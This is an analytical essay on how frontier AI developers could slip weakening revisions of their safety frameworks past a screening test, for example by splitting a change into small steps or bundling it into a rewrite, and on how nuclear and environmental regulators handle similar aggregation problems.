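# Ways developers could game a screening test for AI safety policy revisions

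## What is a screening test for safety policy revisions, and why would a developer game it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test their models for severe risks and which safeguards they will apply. They revise these frameworks often. Some revisions fix an error or add a duty, while others weaken the framework by permitting conduct the earlier text did not permit or dropping something it required. A screening test is a short set of questions for deciding which revisions need full review, a slower examination by people other than the drafters. The remaining revisions can go ahead without it.

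A developer that wants to loosen a commitment has a reason to prefer the quick route. It could split the change into pieces too small to notice, or call it a clarification. It could move the commitment into a different document, or publish the revision so close to a model release that any review comes too late. It could also write the original framework so vaguely that no later version counts as weaker.

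### Safety frameworks and their revisions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys the published safety frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR is the research group that introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. The developer describes something a model might become able to do, called a capability threshold, and names the safeguards it will have in place once a model can do it.

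Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) for such models, along with controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers and security against model theft. The developer tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and governance rules specify who decides and who can see the reasoning.

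The frameworks vary more than this outline suggests. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, commitments about when to test in nine, and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. But all twelve developers provide for updating their frameworks.

Anthropic has used that provision more visibly than most. It published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and by July 2026 it had reached the ninth version. The changelog at the back of the policy gives these dates and descriptions:

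| Version | In force from | What Anthropic changed, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Made the approach more flexible, added thresholds, lengthened the interval between tests |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security standard must stop |
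| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold and stated its freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave its oversight trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and changed the circulation and coverage of its risk reports |

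Nearly thirteen months separate the first two versions. The four revisions after version 3.0 came between 27 and 43 days apart.

Revisions also differ enormously in importance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. By contrast, version 3.2 only added oversight.

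Yet the policy's amendment clause sets the same process for every change, from a corrected typo to a rewrite. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose the change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight trust. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a record of what changed, on or before the day it takes effect.

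### The case for easy revision

Developers write frameworks about a technology they do not yet understand well, and some of what they write turns out to be wrong. A remedy that made every revision hard would also make these mistakes hard to correct.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required testing every three months and set a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests had to show a model would stay below a threshold even after much more scaling. A year later, the company reviewed its own compliance on the page where it logs policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days late, which the company said had allowed better work. Its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.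 If the text had been impossible to change, Anthropic could have kept breaking it or done a calculation it did not believe in, and either habit teaches staff to ignore the document.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI similarly argues that the much larger rewrite of 2026 was, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, because it was honest about the company's constraints. GovAI also worried that other companies would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

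Each position can be right about some revisions. A developer might revise its policy to fix an unworkable testing interval, or to withdraw a promise to hold back a model. A procedure that treats these revisions alike will be too slow for the first or too lax for the second, which is the argument for sorting revisions before reviewing them.

### How nuclear plants sort their changes

US nuclear regulation has dealt with this sorting problem for more than half a century. A nuclear power plant operates under a licence supported by a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and analyses possible accidents. Operators constantly replace valves and rewrite procedures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would have little time for other work if it had to approve each change.

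The governing rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.59. The operator's engineers first establish that a change is safe and will work. The rule then determines whether the operator must also seek the regulator's approval. The industry's manual, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), calls the rule "a threshold for regulatory review-not the final determination of safety".

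The operator's staff first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a design function (a job that the safety analysis assumes a piece of equipment will do), the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. If not, the operator goes ahead with the change and keeps a note of its reasons, but does not have to report the change under this rule.

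A change that fails the screen gets a written evaluation against eight criteria. Four cover "more than minimal" increases in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, and the consequences of either event. Two cover accidents of a new type and malfunctions with a new result. The last two cover the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material and departures from the approved methods of calculation. The operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change if it meets any of the eight criteria or would alter the technical specifications in the licence. Otherwise the operator may proceed on its own authority, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a report summarising such evaluations.

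In two examples from the Nuclear Energy Institute, whether a change needs an evaluation depends on how it affects the safety analysis. In the first, a plant wants to move its staff from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so that mid-shift inspection rounds take place every six hours instead of every four. This needs an evaluation, even though it looks like a staffing matter, because the safety analysis assumes that a broken pipe could go unnoticed for four hours at most. In the second, the plant transfers responsibility for authorising radioactive liquid releases from the shift supervisor to someone else. This passes the screen, although it sounds alarming, because nothing in the safety analysis depends on who authorises the releases.

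Much of this also applies to a policy text. The screen only decides who reviews a change, so an operator can fail it without doing anything wrong. It compares the change with a written document, which outsiders could in principle check. Removals and additions count as changes, and so do changes to the methods the operator uses to show that the plant is safe. For an AI developer, the equivalent of changing those methods would be changing how it tests its models.

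Other parts do not carry over, because the nuclear criteria rest on physical quantities, such as the dose of radiation from an accident. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rely even more on numbers by letting operators use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is no more than minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nobody can calculate how replacing "will" with "aims to" in an AI safety framework would change accident frequency, so a reviewer has to judge what the words permit.

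The larger gap is the lack of a regulator. When an anonymous member of the public asked why plants could install digital controls without review, NRC staff (2020) pointed to two safeguards in a draft reply: operators must document why they did not seek an amendment, and NRC inspectors periodically check how operators apply the rule. The staff conceded that where no amendment is necessary, the NRC takes no action and the public gets no hearing. An AI developer that screened its own revisions would have no inspector checking its work unless someone created that role. It would also be comparing those revisions against a text that it wrote itself and that no regulator approved.

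### The simple test and five ways past it

A stripped-down version of such a screen for safety frameworks might look like this. It is an invented example, referred to from here on as the simple test. A reviewer takes the new text of the framework, compares it with the version just before it, and answers four questions. Does the revision

1. raise a capability level that triggers safeguards?
2. reduce a required safeguard?
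3. reduce or delay testing?
4. reduce what outsiders can see?

If any answer is yes, the revision gets full review. If all four are no, it goes ahead.

The test is easy to apply and gives sensible results in easy cases. A reviewer can answer the questions from a redline, the marked-up comparison of old and new text that Anthropic has published with most of its smaller revisions. Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy doubled the testing interval, so the answer to the question about testing is yes, whatever one thinks of the reasons. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to approve the choice of external reviewers and to request more reviews. The answer to all four questions is no for that change, which nobody would want to delay.

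Any short list of questions will have gaps. Until version 3.4, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. This change passes the question about visibility, which concerns only outsiders, although the people best placed to notice a problem may see less than before. The five tactics would work even if the questions covered everything, because each targets a different part of the procedure around the questions.

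A developer can get a large change past the screen by splitting it into small revisions, because the reviewer judges each revision separately. Read literally, the question about testing catches even a one-day delay. But sending every such delay to full review would defeat much of the purpose of screening, so in practice reviewers allow some slack. Suppose a reviewer lets delays of up to a week pass. Thirteen one-week revisions could then turn a quarterly test into a half-yearly one without the reviewer ever assessing the full change from three months to six. The nuclear rule also compares each change with a moving baseline, because the safety report is treated as including changes the operator has already made under the rule. However, the industry manual has a test for when linked changes should be evaluated together.

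A developer can game the test by calling a change a clarification and saying that the looser meaning was intended all along. If the reviewer accepts this, no threshold has risen and no safeguard has shrunk, because the old text merely expressed them badly. The reviewer then answers no to all four of the test's questions, relying entirely on the developer's account of what the old text meant.

A developer can avoid the test by moving a commitment into a document the test doesn't cover. Suppose a developer moves its testing schedule, word for word, from the framework into a technical annex. The commitment is no weaker, so the revision passes. Six months later the developer edits the annex, and no reviewer compares the versions because the framework itself has not changed. Frameworks already rely on companion documents that are revised separately. Anthropic, for example, keeps its safety goals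 in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) lists one goal, on finding weaknesses in the company's own safeguards, that Anthropic completed on October 6, 2026 and removed from the Roadmap on October 19. The removal is no sign of a weakening, since Anthropic reported the goal as met, but a reviewer who read only successive versions of the policy would have missed it.

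The simple test has no timing requirements, so a developer can game it by publishing a revision the day before it releases a model. The reviewer correctly answers yes and full review begins, but by the time the reviewers object, the public has been using the model under the revised policy for weeks.

A developer can game the screen by starting with a vague policy. The reviewer compares each revision with the earlier text, the baseline, and all four questions are about whether something has risen, shrunk or slipped relative to it. If the framework promises "appropriate testing at suitable intervals", a yearly test satisfies that promise as well as a weekly one does, and hardly any later wording could weaken it. The developer writes the vague text before the first revision exists, possibly years before anyone runs a screen.

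### The pressure on developers, and the question of motive

A commitment to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until a model gets close to the threshold. Then it suddenly becomes hard to keep, while competitors continue to release their models.

The most useful testimony on this comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and later explained publicly why version 3.0 abandoned its binding commitments. Brittney Gallagher sets out his account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that draws on the Midas Project's tracking of such policies. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which Karnofsky said created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He did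 not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky favoured the rewrite, so his account is also an argument for it, but it is an unflattering admission for a company insider to make.

He describes pressure on measurement. The same pressure applies to the policy's text, which is easier to change. A company can raise a capability threshold by revising the policy and giving a reason, without anyone saying anything false about a model, whereas denying a capability that a model has requires someone to misread or misreport test results. The law may also encourage revision. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, as Gallagher notes, which makes violating the framework riskier than changing it.

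Some companies have broken their safety policies without revising them. xAI's framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. By Gallagher's account, the company released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A screening test for revisions would not catch this.

Anthropic attributes its own retreat to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

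Developers sometimes slow down despite competition, however. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), nine months after the company gave up its binding promise to pause.

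Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had also told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this finding on what the company expects from future models. Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold by itself. This one case can't show whether Karnofsky was right that the old policy discouraged candour. Under the new policy, such an admission no longer triggers an automatic halt, which could explain why Anthropic made it, but the company might have made it under the old policy too.

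The same difficulty affects all the evidence on revisions. Gallagher attributes the weakening of commitments to a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, and expressly not to negligence. The five tactics can also occur without anyone intending them. A conscientious drafter who fixes problems as they come up will produce a series of small revisions. Releases prompt people to reread the framework, so revisions cluster around releases. Early texts are vague partly because their drafters did not know enough to be precise. In the testing interval example, Anthropic missed a three-month deadline and then replaced it with a six-month one. A company could make that change either to escape a commitment or because it had learned that quarterly testing led to rushed tests.

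The pattern in a published revision is therefore compatible with several motives. Evidence of intention would have to come from drafts, minutes or witnesses, which outsiders rarely see. This matters less for the design of a screening test, because thirteen one-week delays double the 13-week interval whether or not anyone planned them, and a reviewer can catch the doubling without accusing anyone.

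## How can a large weakening pass as a series of small revisions?

In the example of thirteen one-week delays, the reviewer allowed each revision the same fixed slack. A designer could instead set the slack as a percentage, so that one rule works for both large and small quantities. A developer could still get around that rule by splitting a large change into small ones, because percentage changes compound.

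### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a test sends a revision to full review only if it raises some quantity by more than a fraction r of its previous value. A developer that stays just below the limit each time can multiply the quantity by almost (1 + r)^n over n revisions. With a limit of 50%, two revisions can more than double the quantity and five can raise it more than sevenfold. If the developer weakens the policy by shrinking something, such as the number of tests, the factor is about (1 − r)^n, so four cuts of just under 20% leave about 41% of the original.

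A lower limit slows the developer down but doesn't stop it. With a limit of 10% per revision, doubling a quantity takes eight revisions, and with 5% it takes fifteen. At the pace at which Anthropic revised its policy after version 3.0, eight revisions would take about nine months.

If a framework requires testing every three months and the screening test flags only changes of more than 50%, the developer can more than double the interval without triggering a flag. It lengthens the interval to four months, then to five and a half, then to eight, and each increase is under 50%.

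| Revision | Testing interval | Change from the previous version | Change from the three-month text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 to 4 months | +33% | +33% |
| Second | 4 to 5.5 months | +38% | +83% |
| Third | 5.5 to 8 months | +45% | +167% |

Each revision stays within the limit when a reviewer compares it with the previous version, but together the revisions lengthen the interval by 167%, more than three times what the test allows in a single revision. The allowance also grows, because each percentage is calculated from an interval that earlier revisions have already lengthened. The developer could have added at most 1.5 months in the first revision, but could add up to 2.75 months in the third.

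The last column instead compares each revision with the anchor version, the last version that passed full review, which here is the three-month text. The first revision still passes, but the second puts the interval 83% above the anchor and goes to full review. The developer cannot extend the interval past four and a half months without a full review, however many revisions it makes.

### Choosing the earlier text

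The obvious default is to compare a revision with the previous version, since that takes only two documents. Anthropic does this too. In its policy's amendment clause, it promises to record the differences from "the prior draft", but the promise doesn't cover older versions. A developer can get a large weakening past this comparison by splitting it into several small revisions.

A designer could instead use a rolling look-back window, comparing each revision with the text in force twelve months earlier. A developer that made all three changes within a year would fail at the second, but it can pass by spacing them out. Once the four-month interval has been in force for a full year, the reviewer compares five and a half months with four and allows the change. A year after that, the change to eight months passes too. The window still helps, because it limits the lengthening to 50% a year and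 so gives outsiders time to notice the drift and object. A longer window slows the drift further, but it means comparing revisions with texts that nobody has used for years.

A developer can't get around an anchor version by waiting, because the anchor changes only after a full review. It can instead arrange a review it is sure to pass. If friendly reviewers approve the second revision in the example, five and a half months becomes the new anchor, and the third revision is only 45% above it. The developer then reaches eight months after a single full review, in which nobody considered eight months.

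The anchor is therefore only as reliable as the reviewers who can move it. Anthropic's policy already has criteria that would help. It bars outside reviewers of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Under the policy, reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. But these criteria apply to reviews of the reports, and the amendment clause does not require an outside reviewer.

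Publishing each review would also make it easier to spot one that favors the developer. METR's (2026) review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a useful precedent. METR published a review of the text it originally received and an updated review anticipating Anthropic's changes, and recommended that readers refer to the original. A record like this lets outsiders see what a reviewer approved and what the developer changed afterwards.

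Reviewers could also approve a change without moving the anchor. They might accept five and a half months as reasonable for now but still measure later changes from three months, so every further extension would need their approval. This is safer, but it is hard on a developer whose original number was a mistake, because the developer would have to defend each small adjustment against a figure that everyone agrees was wrong. Even with an ordinary anchor, some results look odd. After the first revision in the example, a change from 4 months to 4.6 goes to full review, although it lengthens the interval by only 15%.

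### Changes that have no unit

Percentages can only measure changes to numbers, and most of a safety framework is text. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, changed in two opposing ways that are hard to weigh against each other. Until version 3.3, it covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current wording requires that the model be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human specialists, which is harder to meet. But the required scale of damage is now lower, since the old text concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and the new text includes damage comparable to it.

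There is no formula for the net effect of these two changes, but the wording matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 Risk Report conceded that the company's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company would have had to argue mainly about the size of the disaster.

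For such changes, a screening test can count the commitments that have loosened since the anchor version. The reviewer checks whether the new text of each commitment permits anything that the anchor version ruled out, and sends the revision to full review once, say, three commitments have loosened. Counting is quick, but it gives a reporting deadline the same weight as a promise to halt training. A developer can also lower the count by merging two commitments into one sentence.

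A test is harder to game if the reviewer lists every commitment that has changed since the anchor version, with the old and new wordings side by side. The test can then treat commitments differently, for instance by requiring full review the first time anyone loosens a capability threshold. Making the list takes judgement, and reviewers will sometimes disagree, but their disagreements will be about whether specific wording is looser.

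Even a number in the policy text can mislead. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been defined by a doubling in every version since February 2026, so a percentage test would have recorded no change, even though the revisions altered what had to double and the baseline for comparison.

### Three definitions of automated AI research

Anthropic defined this threshold three times in less than five months. When a model crosses it and counts as "highly capable", the company must obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers the model if the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. Some of the company's promises about competitors also apply only to highly capable models, including a promise to delay development as needed if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Making the threshold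 harder to meet postpones these duties.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it had meant the first.

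Measures of research output and of overall progress differ widely here, because output is only one ingredient of progress. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Two months later, Anthropic did not believe AI was making its research even twice as fast.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled the ambiguity on April 2 by defining two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that a company's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. For the second, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must be one that "could lead to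 even greater acceleration". In a footnote's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two normal years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic described version 3.1 as mostly clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes to this definition. The threshold became harder to meet than it had seemed to readers who took it to mean doubled productivity. Adding the replacement route and allowing the company to rely on expected progress made it easier to meet. The baseline also changed, from progress in 2018–2024 in version 3.0 to an estimate of how fast AI would be advancing now without AI's help in version 3.1. That change could make the threshold easier or harder to meet.

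On July 8, version 3.4 added a requirement that progress also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, sustained over at least three generations of models. The trend must also be one that "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration, whereas previously it only had to be one that could. Both edits make the threshold harder to meet, and nothing in the revision makes it easier to meet by this route.

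Anthropic justifies this with a scenario in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. The company argues that such a trend could continue, with gains from AI offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but admits that this has been difficult to define.

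The argument makes sense for a threshold about acceleration. But a company in that scenario would owe much of its progress to AI systems, and depending on them could be dangerous even if the pace never changed. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers some of this danger, but it does not trigger the mandatory external review.

Suppose an index measures yearly AI progress, its 2018–2024 average was 8, and the fastest sustained rate without AI help was 10. In the first case, human-driven progress has slowed, and in the second, extra investment has sped it up.

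| | Human-driven progress slows | Human-driven progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Rate expected now without AI help | 6 | 12 |
| Actual rate | 13 | 18 |
| Version 3.0 requires | 16, not met | 16, met |
| Version 3.1 requires | 12, met | 24, not met |
| Version 3.4 requires | 20, not met | 24, not met |

The table assumes that the other conditions hold and leaves out the replacement route. The step from 3.0 to 3.1 makes the threshold easier to meet in one case and harder in the other. The step from 3.1 to 3.4 can only make it harder.

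### Comparing July with February

A reviewer who compared version 3.4 only with version 3.1 would see the historical comparison as an entirely new requirement. But the February definition, in version 3.0, also measured progress against history, so part of the July revision restored something that the April revision had removed, perhaps by accident. The scenario that worried Anthropic in July would not have met the February definition either, provided that progress had stayed near its 2018–2024 pace.

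The acceleration route now requires at least as much speed as it did in February, and usually more, because the fastest sustained rate will normally be higher than the average for the period, and progress now has to double a present-day estimate as well. But the company can now also cross the threshold through the replacement route or on the basis of expected progress.

The direct comparison also shows that the baseline no longer refers to named years. Outsiders could use public records to argue about AI progress between 2018 and 2024. They have much less evidence to use when the baseline is Anthropic's estimate of a world without AI assistance, or the fastest progress the company itself has observed.

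The sequence is still not a good example of successful splitting, because the simple test would have sent version 3.4 to full review for raising a capability level, even when compared only with the version just before it. An anchor version would have helped the reviewer work out how much had really changed, and some of what the reviewer found would have counted in Anthropic's favour.

There is also little sign that the July revision spared Anthropic an awkward finding in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes that month's Risk Report, in which Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If research had not doubled in speed, progress in capabilities probably hadn't either, so the April definition would have led to the same result. This inference relies on Anthropic's own estimate,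 which was getting harder to check. The Next Web notes that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning they no longer registered gains in capability.

On November 2, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the harder definition of the threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations for the next generation of models. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reported that no current model had crossed it. Later that month, in the filing that Zinner quotes, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Both statements relied on expected progress, which the April revision had made part of the definition. If anyone had reworded the threshold to keep it out of reach, the change delayed meeting it by only a few months.

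IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report with long translated extracts, quotes Anthropic as saying in the November 2 filing that it had been slow to notice a large increase in its research speed and might be slow again. A threshold that depends on observed rates can therefore trigger late, whatever its wording. Anthropic also said in the filing that it was considering another revision to keep humans in control of frontier model development. Whoever reviews that revision will have to decide whether to use version 3.4, version 3.0 or something older as the baseline.

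### Bundling: one weakening inside a rewrite

The change to the same threshold is larger when measured from before version 3.0. In version 2.1, Anthropic had split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like.

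Two weeks later, version 3.0 came into force without the lower level. It addressed part of the concern behind that level with a new threshold for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, and with a promise to discuss such risks in Risk Reports. But it no longer included a test of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, which the company was finding hard to rule out.

Anthropic made that change as part of a complete rewrite. Bundling, the reverse of splitting, means including one weakening among so many other changes that reviewers pay it little attention. The screening test will still catch a rewrite, because the answer to several of its questions will be yes. But the full review that follows can miss the weakening, because reviewers with limited time face dozens of changes and start with the most dramatic.

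The most dramatic change in version 3.0 was the end of the binding commitment to hold back dangerous models, which Semafor reported as a dropped pledge to pause development. Anthropic explained the change in the introduction to the new policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". The same post noted that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The entry-level research threshold was much easier to overlook than this change.

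The published record made the smaller changes hard to find. Anthropic's update page has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. There is an innocent explanation for version 3.0, because a redline of a full rewrite would mark almost all the text as deleted or new. But the changelog entry for version 3.0 doesn't list the individual changes either. It is two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement.

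Outsiders had to compare the versions themselves. GovAI's assessment set out what had changed. Zvi wrote one post about the implications of replacing version 2.2 and a second that evaluated version 3.0 "as a new document". Evaluating a policy as a new document is a sensible way to judge whether it is good, but it won't reveal that a commitment has been removed.

Anthropic had done better with an earlier overhaul. The changelog for version 2.0 has eleven entries with headings, and Anthropic gave reasons for most of them. The eighth entry is mainly about which attackers the company's security standards cover, but in its second sentence Anthropic also said it had removed a commitment from the lower standard to protect models against scaled attacks and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). The company explained why it thought distillation was not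 yet a serious concern for those models. The disclosure was honest, but a reviewer skimming the headings would have missed the removal.

For a rewrite, a table would be more useful than a redline. It would list every commitment in the old text and show whether the new text keeps, changes, moves or drops it. The developer's staff need this information anyway to comply with the new policy.

Bundling is especially damaging when a test uses an anchor version. If reviewers approve a rewrite as a whole, the entire text becomes the new anchor, including clauses that none of them examined. Any weakening they missed then becomes part of the standard for judging later revisions. Reviewers can prevent this by updating the anchor clause by clause, replacing a clause only if the published review names it and gives a reason for accepting the change.

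### Each clause, and the whole

Checking each clause separately can miss a large weakening, because a developer can split it across clauses as well as over time. A single revision might lengthen the testing interval by 40%, cut the share of models tested by 30%, and cut the expert hours spent on each test by 30%. Each change is below a 50% limit, even against the anchor version, but together they reduce the expert hours spent on testing to about 35% of the original. A reviewer would find this only by asking how the revision affects testing as a whole. For much the same reason, some regulated industries have aggregation rules, which require reviewers to judge several changes as one.

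A test based only on the total change would fail differently, because a developer could offset a loss with a gain. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a new weapons threshold and dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It argued that the old commitment added needless complexity, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may have been a fair exchange, but the full reviewers should decide that, so the screening test should not let a gain in one clause cancel a loss in another.

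Reviewers need to check Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy both clause by clause and as a whole. It made the "highly capable" threshold harder to meet, so external review is mandatory in fewer cases. It also let different outside reviewers each cover part of a Risk Report, as long as each section has at least one reviewer, and let a report omit models and activities from the 30 days before publication. One change strengthened disclosure by requiring Anthropic to say where it had redacted a public report, though the company said it was already doing this. Someone checking clause by clause would flag the threshold but might treat the other changes as minor. All four affect how much outsiders can learn from a Risk Report, so a reviewer has to read them together to judge whether outside scrutiny has become weaker.

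## What rules have other regulated industries used against splitting?

Nuclear operators, banks, railways and medical device makers can make changes without prior approval if each change is small enough. Their regulators have had to decide when several small changes count as one large one. Some group changes that depend on each other or serve one purpose. Others group changes made close together, or count every change since the last version they approved.

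### Changes that belong together

A US nuclear operator evaluates each element of a change separately unless the elements are linked. The Nuclear Energy Institute's manual uses "interdependence" as a test for linking. Two elements are linked if one makes the other necessary, or if the operator is making both to deal with the same design or operational issue. The manual's example is a pump upgrade that also requires a change to the cooling water. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2016) discussion draft on digital equipment applies the same test at the screening stage. Its example is a digital pump whose electronics need new heating and air conditioning.

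The rule works mainly against lumping, or hiding a bad change behind a good one. An operator that makes two unrelated changes at the same time has to evaluate each by itself. The NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), explains that a change that adds safety margin should not keep another change from NRC review. Suppose an operator strengthens its backup power and, in the same week, fits a slower emergency valve. The plant might look no worse if the two changes were evaluated together, but the slower valve may need the NRC's approval when evaluated by itself. The NRC also forbids offsetting between criteria, so milder consequences cannot make up for a more likely accident.

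The linking test is weak against splitting. The manual says that linked elements "can be evaluated together" but doesn't require it. Two small delays to the same valve, made a year apart, would also probably not count as linked, because each works without the other.

Fixed limits do more to stop slow erosion. In one example from the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft, a plant's safety analysis assumes that an emergency diesel generator starts within 12 seconds. A new relay that delays the start from 10 seconds to 12 passes the screen, and one that delays it to 13 does not. The operator gains nothing by splitting a longer delay into smaller changes, because the limit stays at 12 seconds.

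The allowance for radiation doses does change as the dose rises. An operator may raise the calculated dose from an accident by up to a tenth of the gap between the current figure and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the current figure is 5, the operator can add 2 rem the first time and 1.8 the second. Seven such increases would take the dose past 15 rem, which would have needed NRC approval if done in one step. But each increase is smaller than the last, and the dose can never pass the limit. In the testing-interval example, by contrast, the developer's allowance grew with every revision and had no cap.

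The NRC introduced this slack deliberately. By the Nuclear Energy Institute's account, the industry and the NRC had interpreted the old rule differently, and the disagreement became acute in 1996. Operators were spending heavily on paperwork for insignificant changes, and they withdrew some beneficial changes when they learned that these would need a licence amendment. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, mainly to let changes with minimal safety impact go ahead without approval.

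The manual and the inspectors' guidance still differ slightly on which changes count as linked. The manual accepts a shared purpose, whereas the NRC describes linked changes as ones that can't be separated "for functional reasons". A shared purpose is much easier to claim, so an operator could present a doubtful change as part of a wider upgrade and have the two evaluated together.

Under US air-pollution law, whether a company needs a permit can depend on whether its projects are related. A factory modification faces a demanding review if it would raise emissions significantly, which for nitrogen oxides means by at least 40 tons a year. The company therefore has a reason to present a 90-ton expansion as three 30-ton projects. In 1993 guidance about a 3M site in Minnesota, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for signs of a single plan, such as funding applications and statements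 by company representatives.

In 2009 the EPA adopted a different test, under which projects count as one if they are "substantially related" technically or economically. It also presumed that projects three or more years apart were unrelated, unless there was evidence to the contrary, so a company could wait three years between projects to benefit from the presumption. After an environmental group objected, the agency suspended the test, proposed in 2010 to revoke it, but brought it into effect in 2018. For most of a decade, companies could not be sure which test would last.

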